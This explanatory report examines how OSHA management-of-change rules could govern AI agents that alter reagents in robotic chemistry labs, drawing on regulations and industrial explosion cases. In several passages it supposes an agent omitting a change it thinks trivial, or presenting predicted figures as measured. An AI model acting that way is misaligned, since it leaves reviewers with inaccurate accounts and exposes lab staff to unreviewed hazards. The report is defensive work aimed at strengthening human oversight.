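# Management of change for chemistry agents: when a swapped reagent or reaction needs a new hazard review

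## What is management of change, and why consider it for chemistry agents?

Management of change (MOC) is the written procedure by which a company reviews and authorises a proposed change to a chemical process before anyone makes it. It is part of process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it of plants that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. In a research laboratory, the chemist at the bench has usually judged such changes, by noticing that today's experiment differs from yesterday's and thinking about what the difference might do. In some automated laboratories, a robot now carries out experiments proposed by an AI agent, a program built around a language model that selects its own next steps towards a goal.

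Suppose a safety committee has reviewed a small oxidation. The plan names a mild oxidant, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) as the solvent, a temperature of 40 °C and a sealed two-millilitre vial. The robot runs the reaction and the yield is poor, so the agent searches the literature and proposes a stronger oxidant for the next run. This changes one line in the plan file. Before the robot acts on it, somebody has to know whether the new oxidant reacts with DMSO, how much heat the mixture gives off and how fast, whether gas will build up in the sealed vial, what by-products will end up in the waste bottle, and whether the seals and tubing can withstand them. The earlier review does not settle these points because the committee examined a different mixture.

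OpenAI connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, a chemistry AI that Molecule.one links to its own robotic laboratory, and set the pair to improve Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the model suggested adding mild oxidants, and the laboratory compared ten of them. The largest correction that human chemists made to the experimental plans was to avoid DMSO as a solvent, because they were concerned that it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. OpenAI does not say whether they feared spoiled data or a dangerous reaction. Either way, their concern was about the combination, since DMSO is a very common solvent that becomes a worry only alongside certain other substances.

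### How a reaction does harm

Heat is the usual starting point. Many reactions release it, and most reactions speed up as they warm; a common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles with every 10 °C. Heat loss through the vessel wall grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and its surroundings. If the reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it, the mixture warms and the reaction accelerates, producing heat even faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction. The solvent may boil, and the mixture may get hot enough for a component to start decomposing, often releasing more energy and gas than the intended reaction would have.

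A simple estimate shows how far the temperature could climb if no heat escaped at all:

ΔT = (Q × c) / C

Here Q is the heat released per mole of reagent consumed, c is the concentration of that reagent in moles per litre, and C is the heat needed to warm one litre of the mixture by one degree. For a reaction in toluene, C is about 1.5 kilojoules. If the reagent is at one mole per litre and the reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, the temperature could rise by about 67 °C, so a mixture that starts at 25 °C would stay below toluene's boiling point of 111 °C. A substitute reagent that releases 200 kilojoules per mole would double the rise to about 133 °C and take the mixture well past its boiling point. Doubling the concentration of the original reagent would have the same effect without introducing a new chemical.

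The formula gives the size of the rise but not its speed, which depends on the vessel. A few microlitres in a plastic well lose heat almost at once. Scaling a vessel up a millionfold, from ten microlitres to ten litres, cuts the wall area per litre about a hundredfold if the shape stays the same. A recipe that has run safely thousands of times on a screening plate may therefore be unsafe in a reactor.

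Even a reaction that stays cool can burst a sealed container if it produces enough gas. Other mixtures produce poisons, as when household bleach and acid give off chlorine. Some products, such as organic peroxides, can explode after the reaction is over, so the person at risk may be whoever evaporates the solvent or empties the waste.

For these reasons, a hazard review covers a particular combination of chemicals, amounts, conditions and equipment. The supplier's safety data sheet for each substance informs the review but cannot replace it. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* state that employers must supplement the data sheets with information on the process chemistry, including runaway and overpressure hazards where these apply. Many substitutions leave the hazards unchanged, and some reduce them, but the new reagent's name alone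 does not show what effect a substitution will have.

### The terms that industry uses

Process Safety Management (PSM) is the OSHA standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, for processes that hold listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities. It mainly aims to prevent releases that could injure workers or the surrounding community. It requires, among other things, process safety information, which is a written record of the chemicals, the chemistry, the safe limits and the equipment. OSHA wrote the standard for industrial plants, and a laboratory that borrows from it often does so by choice.

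A process hazard analysis (PHA) is a structured study in which a team uses that record to work out what could go wrong, from what cause and with what result. The team may be as small as two people, and at least one member must know the process. According to OSHA's guidelines, the analysis depends on the team's judgement and assumptions, which the team should write down. A checklist suits a stable process but works poorly after extensive change, because it may miss the latest alterations. This limitation matters a good deal for a laboratory meant to alter its reactions every few days.

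A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is one way to carry out a PHA. The team goes through the process part by part, applying guide words such as "more", "no" and "other than" to identify possible departures from the design, and asks what could cause each departure and what would follow. In the oxidation above, the team would apply "more" to temperature to consider overheating, and "other than" to the oxidant to consider a substitute.

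Management of change applies once the PHA is complete. OSHA's guidelines define a change as any modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials or processing conditions other than a replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A fresh bottle of the same solvent at the same grade is therefore a replacement in kind, while a different solvent is a change. Operators may adjust a process freely within its established limits, but any operation outside them needs review and approval first. A checklist and an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a new hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

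OSHA's guidelines list the usual origins of a change in process technology, including experimentation, a change of catalyst, and new operating conditions meant to improve yield. Such changes make up much of the work of an agent that optimises reactions. The guidelines also bring temporary changes under the procedure because they have caused a number of catastrophes. This is relevant to laboratory agents because almost every change in a research laboratory is temporary.

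Applying management of change to chemistry agents requires a baseline against which to compare changes. The reviewed baseline is the version of a reaction plan that last passed hazard review. An agent-initiated change is a departure from that baseline proposed by an AI agent rather than a person.

### Changing a setting and changing the chemistry

Chemists describe the work of an automated laboratory as a loop with four stages: design, make, test and analyse. At the design stage, a person or a program decides which mixtures to try. Robots then dispense, heat and stir them. Instruments measure what has formed, and software converts the measurements into yields, which inform the next design. In the Chan–Lam project, GPT-5.4 supplied the proposals. Maria turned the selected ones into detailed instructions, ran the reactions, analysed the raw data and returned the results to GPT-5.4, and the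 system then proposed a more focused second round. A change to the chemistry enters this loop at the design stage, and the robot makes the mixture next unless someone builds in a stop.

Such loops are older than language models. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) cites a mobile robot that ran 688 photocatalyst experiments over eight days in 2020, directed by a Bayesian search. This type of optimiser works within a space of conditions that people define beforehand, such as 20 to 60 °C, 0.1 to 0.5 moles per litre and one to twelve hours. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the yield, with an uncertainty, for every untried combination. It then picks the combination with the best balance of predicted yield and uncertainty, the robot runs it, and the result updates the model.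 The optimiser cannot choose 70 °C, however poor the yields are, so a review team can study the whole space before the first run.

Like agents, some optimisers change chemicals as well as numerical settings, choosing catalysts or ligands from a list that a person has written. The list can be very long. Kumar and colleagues describe BO-ICL, which uses a language model inside a Bayesian optimiser to make the statistical predictions, and which searched a pool of 360,000 candidates in live catalyst experiments. The pool was fixed in advance, but no team could have examined each candidate individually. For hazard review, the important questions are whether people set the limits of the search and whether they understood what was inside them.

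A language-model agent need not have such limits. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a controller that interprets a goal, breaks it into actions, calls chemistry tools, takes in the results and revises the plan. They note that an error in a text decision can carry over into a physical experiment. In early examples from 2023, Coscientist combined GPT-4 with documentation search, code and laboratory hardware, and ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that these studies showed language models closing parts of the loop within a bounded apparatus, which is well short of an unattended general scientist.

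The projects of 2026 gave the model more freedom at the design stage. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes that GPT-5.4 was "not choosing from a fixed menu of additives or conditions". The model started with an idea about greener solvents, moved to a question about the reaction's mechanism, and changed direction again when the chemists asked it to keep the starting materials fixed and explore other conditions. The additive that eventually raised yields was TEMPO, which chemists had not considered as a systematic way to improve this coupling. An agent's value in research comes largely from proposals like this, which an existing hazard review is least likely to cover.

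In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one had a model devise a new reaction. Maria and Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, set out to join two common kinds of building block and delete a nitrogen atom in one vessel. *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a dated account of the work. The system produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days. Maria then laid out 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and human chemists adjusted the plans before the robots ran them. Nearly all of them failed to remove the nitrogen. The chemists ran tests and traced the failure to two ingredients, present together in almost all the mixtures, whose incompatibility neither the people nor the AI had noticed. The chemists ran more experiments themselves and told the system to change the troublesome ingredient while adjusting other conditions, and 37 of the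 next 96 runs succeeded.

The incompatibility caused a plate of reactions to fail, and the report mentions no injury or damage. Still, the chemists had looked at the plans and missed a clash between two ingredients, which is the kind of problem a hazard review is meant to find. This is a reason to doubt that a chemist's quick look at the plan is enough protection. The chemists were presumably checking for chemical success more than for danger, so the case is little evidence of how a dedicated safety review would have fared. The fix replaced an ingredient and changed other conditions in the same step, and in a plant covered by PSM either change could have required MOC.

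People kept close control of both projects. In the OpenAI work, chemists chose four proposals from a shortlist to test, reviewed the experimental plans and retained control of the equipment. Kumar and colleagues would call this supervised physical execution, the third of their five levels of laboratory autonomy, in which a human authorises key steps or resolves exceptions. At the fourth level, the system selects and runs experiments on its own within a "predefined safe domain". *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent of roughly this kind, which acts within campaign limits that humans set. At the fifth level, the system can reformulate its plans with minimal human intervention, though still under explicit safety controls. As laboratories move up this scale, informal checks by a chemist who happens to be reading the plan become less frequent, and a deliberate procedure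 has to replace them.

Whether MOC can be that procedure depends on two questions. The first is which changes need a new hazard review and which the old review still covers. Sending every temperature adjustment to a committee would halt the laboratory's work, but checking only for banned chemicals would have allowed the DMSO plan.

The other question is whether the review can keep up with the machine. Molecule.one (2025) reported in October that its laboratory had been running 12,000 reactions a week for a month, more than one a minute around the clock. That figure overstates the burden on reviewers, since reactions on a plate share most of their ingredients and a team can review them as a group. The 10,080 reactions of the Chan–Lam project came in only two cycles. A better measure is how often the agent produces a new plan. Maria took half an hour to lay out the 384 experiments that contained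 the unnoticed incompatibility.

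## What does the OSHA rule require, and does it reach a laboratory?

The United States has legally required management of change for large chemical processes since 1992. The requirement is one short paragraph, (l), of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the PSM standard in the Code of Federal Regulations. Most research laboratories hold too little of any listed chemical for the standard to apply, though they may follow paragraph (l) voluntarily.

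OSHA wrote the standard after a series of disasters. The worst was the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. While the rule was still a proposal, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set the minimum elements the standard had to contain. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice announcing the final rule, lists fourteen of them, including written procedures to manage change. The requirement therefore rests on an act of Congress as well as on OSHA's own judgement.

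The notice also suggests why paragraph (l) is so short. An earlier OSHA report on chemical plants had warned that detailed technical rules "tend to freeze technology", and it recommended standards for how a company manages its hazards. Paragraph (l) lists the matters an employer has to settle but gives no temperatures, quantities or forbidden substitutions, so a laboratory that copies it still has to set its own limits.

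### What an employer must do before a change

Employers must write and follow procedures for managing changes to the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating methods of a covered process, and changes to a facility that affect such a process. Under paragraph (d), which deals with process safety information, "technology" includes the process chemistry, the largest quantity the employer intends to hold, and safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. In the oxidation described earlier, switching to a stronger oxidant would be a change of process chemical. Doubling the concentration of the old oxidant would be a change of technology if it went past the safe limit, even though the chemical stayed the same. Paragraph (l) exempts only replacements in kind, so other changes are covered even if they seem small.

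Before any change, the employer's procedures must address five matters:

1. the technical basis for the change
2. its impact on safety and health
3. modifications to operating procedures
4. the time period necessary for the change
5. the authorization requirements

The Code of Federal Regulations gives each of these only a few words. On a natural reading, the technical basis is the reason for expecting the change to work and the evidence for it, and the authorization requirements are about who must approve it. Paragraph (l) names no method for judging the impact on safety and health. Paragraph (e), on process hazard analysis, is much stricter because it lists acceptable methods, including HAZOP, and requires a team with expertise in both engineering and process operations. An employer could satisfy the wording of paragraph (l) with a much less thorough review. That is a weakness in a rule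 copied for an AI agent, because a language model can write fluent text under all five headings even when nobody has measured anything.

The employer must then inform and train the people whose work the change affects, including operators, maintenance workers and contractors, before the process or the affected part of it starts up. An automated laboratory still has people who empty its waste bottles, clear its blocked needles and service its pumps, and they may never read the reaction plan. If an agent replaces one oxidant with another, the technician who tips the leftovers into a shared solvent drum has at least as much need to know about the change as the chemist who set the agent's goal.

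Two further clauses require the employer to update the process safety information and the operating procedures if the change alters them. The next review depends on these updates. Suppose a committee approves the stronger oxidant and nobody updates the record. A month later the agent proposes raising the temperature from 40 to 60 °C, and the reviewer checks the proposal against data for the mild oxidant. Both changes have been reviewed, but nobody has assessed the stronger oxidant at the higher temperature. For a laboratory agent, updating the record means replacing the old reviewed baseline with the new one.

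Employers must keep information on each chemical's toxicity, exposure limits, physical data, reactivity, corrosivity, and thermal and chemical stability, as well as the hazardous effects of foreseeable accidental mixing. The equipment information includes the materials of construction, the ventilation, and the pressure relief system and its design basis. Employers must also keep an evaluation of what would happen if the process left its safe limits. A new reagent affects several of these entries, so the list is a reasonable guide to what an agent's proposal has to cover.

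Paragraph (i) adds a pre-startup safety review. Employers must carry one out before starting up a new facility. They must also do so after modifying an existing one, if the modification is big enough that the process safety information has to change. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm that:

- the equipment matches its design specifications
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
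- the modified facility has met the requirements of paragraph (l)
- the operators have completed their training

In management of change, people decide on paper whether a change is acceptable. The pre-startup review checks that the plant as built matches what they approved.

A reagent swap alone may not require this second review, even in a covered plant. The standard defines a facility as the buildings, containers or equipment that contain a process. A new oxidant in an old vessel changes the process safety information but does not obviously modify the facility. A laboratory still has good reason to do the check, because a robot draws from whatever bottle is in the assigned position, and even a good review of the plan will not help if someone has loaded the wrong one.

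### Replacement in kind

A replacement counts as in kind if it meets the written design specification, so comparing the new item with the old one is not enough to tell. OSHA's compliance guidelines mention a maintenance department that changes a valve from steel to brass. The brass valve may fit the same pipe and open the same way, but if the specification calls for steel because the fluid corrodes brass, installing it counts as a change.

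Chemists seldom write specifications for reagents, as engineers routinely do for valves. A research plan usually gives a reagent's name, amount and perhaps purity, but not what it must do in the mixture or what it must not do. Without a specification to meet, no substitute can count as a replacement in kind. Strictly, even a fresh bottle of the same reagent doesn't qualify, though few people would insist on a review for that.

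The name on the bottle is often not enough to specify a reagent. Tetrahydrofuran, a common solvent, slowly forms explosive peroxides in contact with air, and suppliers sell it both with and without an additive that slows this down. A specification that reads only "tetrahydrofuran" would allow a swap from the version with the additive to the one without it. A useful specification would state the additive, the purity, the permitted water content and the maximum age of an opened bottle.

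A specification can also be so loose that it exempts the changes the rule is meant to catch. Suppose a plan calls for "a base" in DMSO, and the reviewed version used potassium carbonate, which is fairly mild. Sodium hydride is also a base, but it gives off hydrogen as it reacts, and its mixtures with DMSO have exploded. An agent searching for better yields could propose it and correctly report that it meets the specification as written. To prevent this, a person has to set the specification before the agent makes its proposal, and the specification has to include the properties that matter for safety: the heat and gas the reagent may produce, what else in the vessel it could attack, and what it leaves behind. Two different chemicals might occasionally both meet such a specification, but for most reagent swaps, showing that they do would amount to a hazard review.

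### OSHA's guidance on managing change

OSHA's guidelines are Appendix C of the standard. They are not mandatory, and OSHA states that they neither add to nor detract from the standard's requirements. The broad definition of change given earlier comes from paragraph 11 of the appendix, as does the advice to match the depth of a review to the size of the change. Although it isn't binding, the appendix shows how OSHA, which enforces the standard, understands the word "change".

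Under paragraph 11, computer program revisions and changes to alarms and interlocks are equipment changes. (An interlock blocks an unsafe action, such as heating a vessel while its stirrer is off.) OSHA wrote this with plant control software in mind. By analogy, a laboratory would need to review a new version of the program that limits its heaters. The case is less clear for a new version of the language model behind the agent. If people or separate software check every plan, a new model only changes which plans they check. If the laboratory also relies on the model to screen out hazards, updating it changes a safety system, and the laboratory should test the new version before relying on it.

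OSHA advises employers to establish ways of detecting changes, including temporary ones. This is easier in an automated laboratory that runs from plan files than in a chemical plant, where someone may swap a gasket during a night shift and tell nobody. Software can compare each new plan with the reviewed baseline and flag every difference in seconds. But it can only compare what the files record, which may not include a worn seal or a switch to another supplier's grade of solvent.

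OSHA recommends setting and monitoring a time limit for temporary changes, because they tend to become permanent. The procedure should also ensure that equipment and instructions return to their original state when the change ends. In an optimisation campaign, it is better to limit the number of runs than to set an end date. A laboratory might approve a new solvent for 24 wells on one plate, after which the robot's instructions revert to the old solvent unless someone approves an extension. Otherwise the agent may carry the new solvent into its next campaign as though it were part of the reviewed method.

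OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope* is a one-page training handout that the agency funded but does not necessarily endorse. Its examples go well beyond chemistry and include new chemicals on site, new packaging, running a process while a safety system is out of service, having fewer operators on a shift, and moving from five-day to seven-day operation. A laboratory that lets its robot run through the weekend would be making the last two changes without changing a reagent. The handout also recommends that every system include a category for anything that "feels" like a change but fits nowhere else. Software cannot apply that category as written. The nearest equivalent is to send any difference that no rule has classified to a person by default.

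### Which workplaces the standard covers

The PSM standard applies to a process that involves a listed chemical at or above that chemical's threshold quantity. The thresholds reflect how dangerous a large release would be. For example, the threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 100 pounds for phosgene, a highly poisonous gas. The standard also covers processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4,536 kg) or more of flammable gas, or of liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F, in one location. Exceptions include flammable liquids that are stored in unpressurised tanks and stay below their boiling point without cooling.

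Laboratory quantities are far below the threshold. A two-millilitre vial full of toluene, which is flammable enough to count, holds about 1.7 grams, so it would take some 2.6 million vials to reach the threshold. At 12,000 reactions a week, the rate Molecule.one reported, a laboratory would need more than four years to fill that many, and it would have to keep every one. Laboratories that screen on plates use much smaller volumes.

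An employer cannot avoid the thresholds by dividing a large stock among neighbouring tanks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a "process" includes storage and handling as well as reaction, and interconnected vessels count as one process. So do separate vessels placed where a highly hazardous chemical could be involved in a potential release. Holding less is legitimate, however, and OSHA suggests that small businesses order smaller shipments or disperse their stocks to separate places on the site. Laboratories keep much smaller quantities than these businesses do.

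The thresholds reflect the standard's purpose, which is to prevent catastrophic releases, meaning major emissions, fires or explosions that seriously endanger employees. Amounts below them can still be dangerous; a few grams of an explosive peroxide can blind the person holding the flask. The thresholds also depend on which chemicals are present and in what amount, so two unlisted, non-flammable substances that react violently together would not bring a laboratory under the standard. An agent that changes reagents mainly creates hazards like these, which are small in scale and come from combining chemicals.

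Laboratories instead come under a separate OSHA rule, 29 CFR 1910.1450, known as the Laboratory Standard. Langerman, a chemical safety consultant, summarises its requirements in *Lab-scale process safety management* (2009). A laboratory must have written operating procedures for work with hazardous chemicals and must identify the operations that require prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee. Much of the responsibility for controlling hazards falls on the technically qualified people who work there. The laboratory sets out these arrangements in its Chemical Hygiene Plan, the central document under the standard.

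The prior-approval requirement is the closest thing in laboratory law to management of change, but it applies to the kinds of operation that the laboratory has chosen, whether or not they are new. A change of plan does not automatically trigger it. A laboratory could close much of this gap by adding "any reagent or reaction type that an AI agent proposes and that lies outside the reviewed baseline" to its list of operations that need approval. The review would then be part of the laboratory's own formal plan, although PSM would still not apply.

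OSHA can also apply the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards even where no specific standard exists. In its 1992 notice, OSHA said it had relied on this clause for some industrial processes before it had the PSM standard. The clause gives employers a reason to take reactive hazards seriously at any scale, but it does not set a procedure for handling changes.

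### The position in late 2026

No pending federal proposal looks likely to bring laboratory agents under management of change soon. OSHA has put a revision of PSM on its long-term agenda, the federal list of rules on which agencies expect to take no formal step within a year. Paragraph (l) remains as described above.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel program, the Risk Management Program, to protect the public and the environment outside the facility. It too applies only above threshold quantities. EPA added requirements in 2024, then proposed in February 2026 to remove or soften many of them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists realigning the program with OSHA's PSM standard as one of the agency's aims. The proposal has fourteen substantive topics, from third-party audits to the definition of a retail facility, but neither management of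 change nor laboratories is among them.

Some of the proposed cuts nonetheless concern practices that a laboratory might want for its agents. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), EPA would drop the 2024 provisions on employees' authority to stop work and would no longer require companies to record why they declined a recommendation from a hazard review. EPA thinks such provisions add paperwork without a matching gain in safety, and it estimates total savings of more than $230 million a year. Whether or not the cuts make sense for a refinery, recording why a reviewer was overruled takes little effort in a laboratory where software already logs every plan.

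EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Spencer Fane reported in August that the agency was still reviewing the proposal, which had drawn about 31,000 comments, and would likely issue a final version late in the year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the cuts, still described them as a proposal on 24 September in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Until EPA finishes the rule, companies have to follow the existing requirements.

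### The case for using the rule in laboratories

Without legal pressure, a laboratory needs another reason to adopt management of change. Langerman argues that laboratory accidents have much the same causes as plant accidents, including poor training, missing procedures and unexamined changes. He also argues that the Laboratory Standard has not given researchers enough practical help with these causes. He quotes an estimate by James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute that the accident rate in universities is 10 to 50 times that of the chemical industry. The estimate is weak evidence of the size of the problem, because the range is wide and, as Langerman notes, nobody tracks laboratory accidents well.

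According to Langerman, a university's central office writes a generic Chemical Hygiene Plan for the whole campus, and each research group is supposed to adapt it. Often an administrative assistant puts the group's name on the plan and files it. He says about 40% of laboratory workers, mostly students, leave each year, and their replacements never see the plan. He gives no survey to support this account. But if it is even roughly right for a given laboratory, connecting an agent to that laboratory's approval system would achieve little, because the system doesn't work.

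Langerman would have each laboratory compile process safety information for every process it runs, using nearly the same list as paragraph (d). A group that repeats one type of reaction would need to do this only once. He would then have the laboratory do a hazard analysis with help from the institution's safety staff. Few chemists are trained in HAZOP, but in his experience they readily accept a What-If study, in which the team asks what would happen if, say, the stirrer stopped or the cooling water failed.

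One objection to using management of change in a research laboratory is that it suits organisations that want to keep doing the same thing. A refinery may run one process for decades, so proposed changes are rare, whereas a research laboratory exists to do something different each week. If every difference needs a form and a signature, researchers will stop filling in the forms or, less probably, stop experimenting.

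Langerman accepts that research laboratories are "by definition" in continuous change, but he notes that most changes are small, such as a modest rise in temperature. He proposes that a laboratory agree in advance on which changes are routine and review only significant ones against the five matters in paragraph (l). For an organic synthesis laboratory, he suggests allowing reflux temperatures up to 130 °C, in increments of no more than 10 °C, and keeping a list of solvents that anyone may use without further review. In his example, a graduate student wants to move a reaction from a chlorinated solvent to N-methylpyrrolidone, which is not on the list. The student writes a short proposal addressing the five matters, and the head of the group reviews it. In doing so, they identify the new solvent's greater flammability and different health hazards.

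This answers much of the objection and would work well enough for changes like the student's. But a list of approved solvents has an important gap, because it doesn't cover combinations. DMSO would be on almost any such list, so the list would have allowed it in the Chan–Lam project despite the stronger oxidants. The laboratory would have to approve combinations, or at least record which classes of reagent each solvent must never be mixed with.

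Langerman also concludes that his approach "does not impose a significant bottleneck" on research, but he doesn't report how long reviews took or how many a laboratory had to do. He was writing about students who might change a solvent a few times a month. With an agent that produces a new plan every day, a laboratory would rely far more on the routine category, so it would matter far more whether that category was well defined.

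### What an agent's change request would contain

Neither OSHA nor Langerman wrote with AI agents in mind, so applying paragraph (l) to them is a proposal with no legal force. The five matters convert quite easily into form fields. OSHA's guidelines describe a typical change form for plants, with entries for the purpose of the change, its technical basis, safety considerations, revised procedures, training, pre-startup inspection, duration and approvals. The table below adapts these entries to a laboratory agent and adds the duties on training, records and start-up.

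| Part of the OSHA standard | Field in the request | What the agent can supply | What an accountable person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Differences from the reviewed baseline, purpose, evidence | A draft that labels each figure as measured, published or predicted | Judge whether the evidence justifies the experiment |
| Safety and health | Heat, gas, toxicity, incompatibilities, by-products, waste, equipment limits | Published data, calculations and a list of gaps | Decide whether the data are sufficient, order tests, accept or reject the remaining risk |
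| Operating procedures | New steps for running, stopping, cleaning and disposal | Draft instructions for the robot and the staff | Check the steps against the real equipment |
| Time period | Number of runs or end date, and the return to baseline | A proposed limit | Agree the limit |
| Authorization | Required approver and decision | The approver's name, under the laboratory's rules | Approve, refuse or ask for more |
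| Informing and training | Everyone whose work the change affects | A list and a draft notice | Confirm that those people understand the change |
| Updating records | New safety information and procedures | A draft update | Accept it as the new reviewed baseline |
| Pre-startup review | Match between the approved plan and the loaded materials and equipment | Barcode and sensor readings | Inspect what the sensors cannot confirm |

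The agent can do most of the drafting, and may do it more thoroughly than a busy student would. But ordinary software should generate the list of differences by comparing the two plan files, because the agent may leave out a change it treated as trivial, and the reviewer would then have no reason to look for it.

The safety field is the hardest to fill. Suppose the agent requests the stronger oxidant in DMSO at 40 °C. It predicts that the intended reaction releases 150 kilojoules per mole, and the oxidant is at one mole per litre. Warming a litre of DMSO by one degree takes about 2.15 kilojoules, so the formula given earlier puts the greatest possible rise at about 70 °C. The mixture would reach 110 °C, far below DMSO's boiling point of 189 °C. This calculation is correct but covers only the intended reaction. The danger here is that the oxidant may also attack the DMSO, releasing heat that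 the calculation leaves out. If the form had only a single box for "heat of reaction", the agent could easily miss this. A better form would have a separate entry for every pair of substances in the vessel, require a source for each answer, and not let the agent present a predicted value as a measured one. Where the agent found no data, it would have to leave the entry blank, hold the plan and ask a person.

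Paragraph (l) does not explicitly require a human to authorise a change. It requires employers to address authorization requirements but lets them decide what those are, although OSHA's guidelines refer to "an authorized person" and to approval by departments. An employer could in principle let software approve minor changes, but would still bear the legal duties. For anything beyond a routine change, there are practical reasons to want a named individual who knows the room and its equipment, can order a test, and will have to explain the decision if it goes wrong.

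That person's approval should apply to one exact version of the plan. If the agent revises the plan, even to correct a dispensing error, the software should cancel the approval and compare the new version with the baseline again.

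## What has happened when a reaction was changed without a new hazard review?

Between 1998 and 2016, at least five serious explosions in the United States followed changes to a reaction's recipe, scale or equipment that were made without a proper hazard review. Three happened in chemical plants and two in university laboratories. In most cases, the people who made the change had a sensible reason for it and thought it was minor.

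### Bigger batches with too little cooling

Synthron made additives for paints and powder coatings at a small plant in Morganton, North Carolina. Its workers joined small molecules called acrylic monomers into polymers, a reaction that gives off a lot of heat. They first heated part of the monomer with solvent in a 1,500-gallon reactor and pumped in an initiator, which starts the reaction. Then they slowly added the rest of the monomer with more initiator. The heat boiled the solvent, and a water-cooled condenser above the reactor turned the vapour back into liquid and returned it.

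In January 2006 a customer ordered 12% more than a standard batch would produce. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), the superintendent scaled up the recipe to avoid running two half-size batches and put almost all the extra monomer into the first stage. The plant was also short of one of its two solvents, so the managers made up half the shortfall with the other, which boils at a higher temperature, and used slightly less solvent overall.

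The first stage normally held only about a quarter of the monomer, so a 12% larger order increased the monomer present at the start by 45%. The mixture's boiling point also rose by almost 5 °C, which alone would make the reaction about 1.4 times as fast, by the rule of thumb that reaction rates double with every 10 °C. Together, these changes should roughly double the heat output. The investigators measured both recipes in a calorimeter, which records heat flow, and found that the altered recipe's peak heat output was at least 2.3 times as high.

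The condenser could not remove that much heat. Its water side had collected scale and rust for 30 years, which had probably cut its capacity by at least a quarter. As the pressure rose, solvent vapour leaked from a hatch that workers had fastened with 4 of its 18 clamps, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed one worker, injured 14 people and destroyed the plant.

The managers did ask the plant's chemist, who had been there for three weeks, about the solvents, and the chemist estimated that the boiling point would rise by about 1 °C. Nobody considered the extra monomer. The chemist would have seen it on a form listing every difference from the standard batch sheet, but could not have judged its effect without knowing how much heat the reaction produced and how much the condenser could remove. Synthron had measured neither. An earlier manager had set batch sizes by increasing them until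 the condenser was close to flooding.

With so little information, a management of change reviewer might only have recorded the increase and approved it. The review would have prevented the explosion if the reviewer had held the change because of the missing figures and ordered a test. Synthron's parent company had the equipment for such tests at its European sites.

Morton International's plant in Paterson, New Jersey, had an MOC procedure. The plant made Yellow 96, a dye for tinting fuel, by heating two chemicals together. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, Morton's researchers in England had added one of the chemicals in four equal portions in the laboratory and let the reaction subside after each, which limited how much could react at once. The Paterson staff instead put in everything at the start and then heated the mixture in stages.

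They switched to a single addition to reduce workers' exposure to a toxic chemical. Nobody considered that this also made the heat harder to control. A review that looked only at exposure would have approved the change as an improvement.

In 1996 Morton's plant moved production from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels, to reduce contamination from other dyes, and increased the batch size by about 9%. Together these changes left about 10% less cooling surface for each gallon of mixture. They met Morton's definition of a change, but the plant did not use its management of change procedure. Someone crossed out the old quantities on the batch sheet and wrote in the new ones, but the sheet still specified a 1,000-gallon vessel at the time of the accident.

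Five of the 25 batches made before the move to larger vessels overheated, as did 3 of the 6 made after it. This suggests that the larger vessels made overheating more likely, but the numbers are small. If the eight overheated batches had been distributed at random among all 31, three or more would have been in the last six about one time in six.

On 8 April 1998, the operators started a batch at a higher temperature than the instructions required, left the steam heating on too long and turned on the cooling water too late. The intended reaction ran away and heated the mixture to about 195 °C, where the dye began to decompose and release gas. The pressure blew the hatch off the vessel, and the explosion and fire injured nine people.

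The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's short case digest, *Morton International Explosion*, names both the single addition and the larger batches as decisions that made a runaway more likely. The agency is more cautious about the skipped management of change procedure. Its full investigation lists this as a contributing cause and concludes that a review "likely would have provided another opportunity" to find the hazard. That caution is reasonable because Morton had already missed the hazard in a formal review.

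### When the original review is wrong or missing

Morton carried out a process hazard analysis in January 1995, more than a year before it changed the vessels. The team used the What-If method and wrote "Not Applicable" in answer to the question of what would happen in a runaway reaction. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the team relied on the success of earlier batches and on reassuring information from a pilot plant. The team did not know that the dye could decompose violently.

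Other people in the company knew of the hazard. A test for Morton in 1987 had found that the material decomposed above 220 °C, giving off considerable heat. In 1989 the English researchers faxed the Paterson plant a memo that recommended further tests and a way of adding cooling water directly to the reactor. The process safety information that the team relied on included none of this. The plant had sized the vessel's pressure relief for an external fire. Morton later calculated that a runaway reaction would have needed 116 square inches of vent area, but the rupture disk provided about 28.

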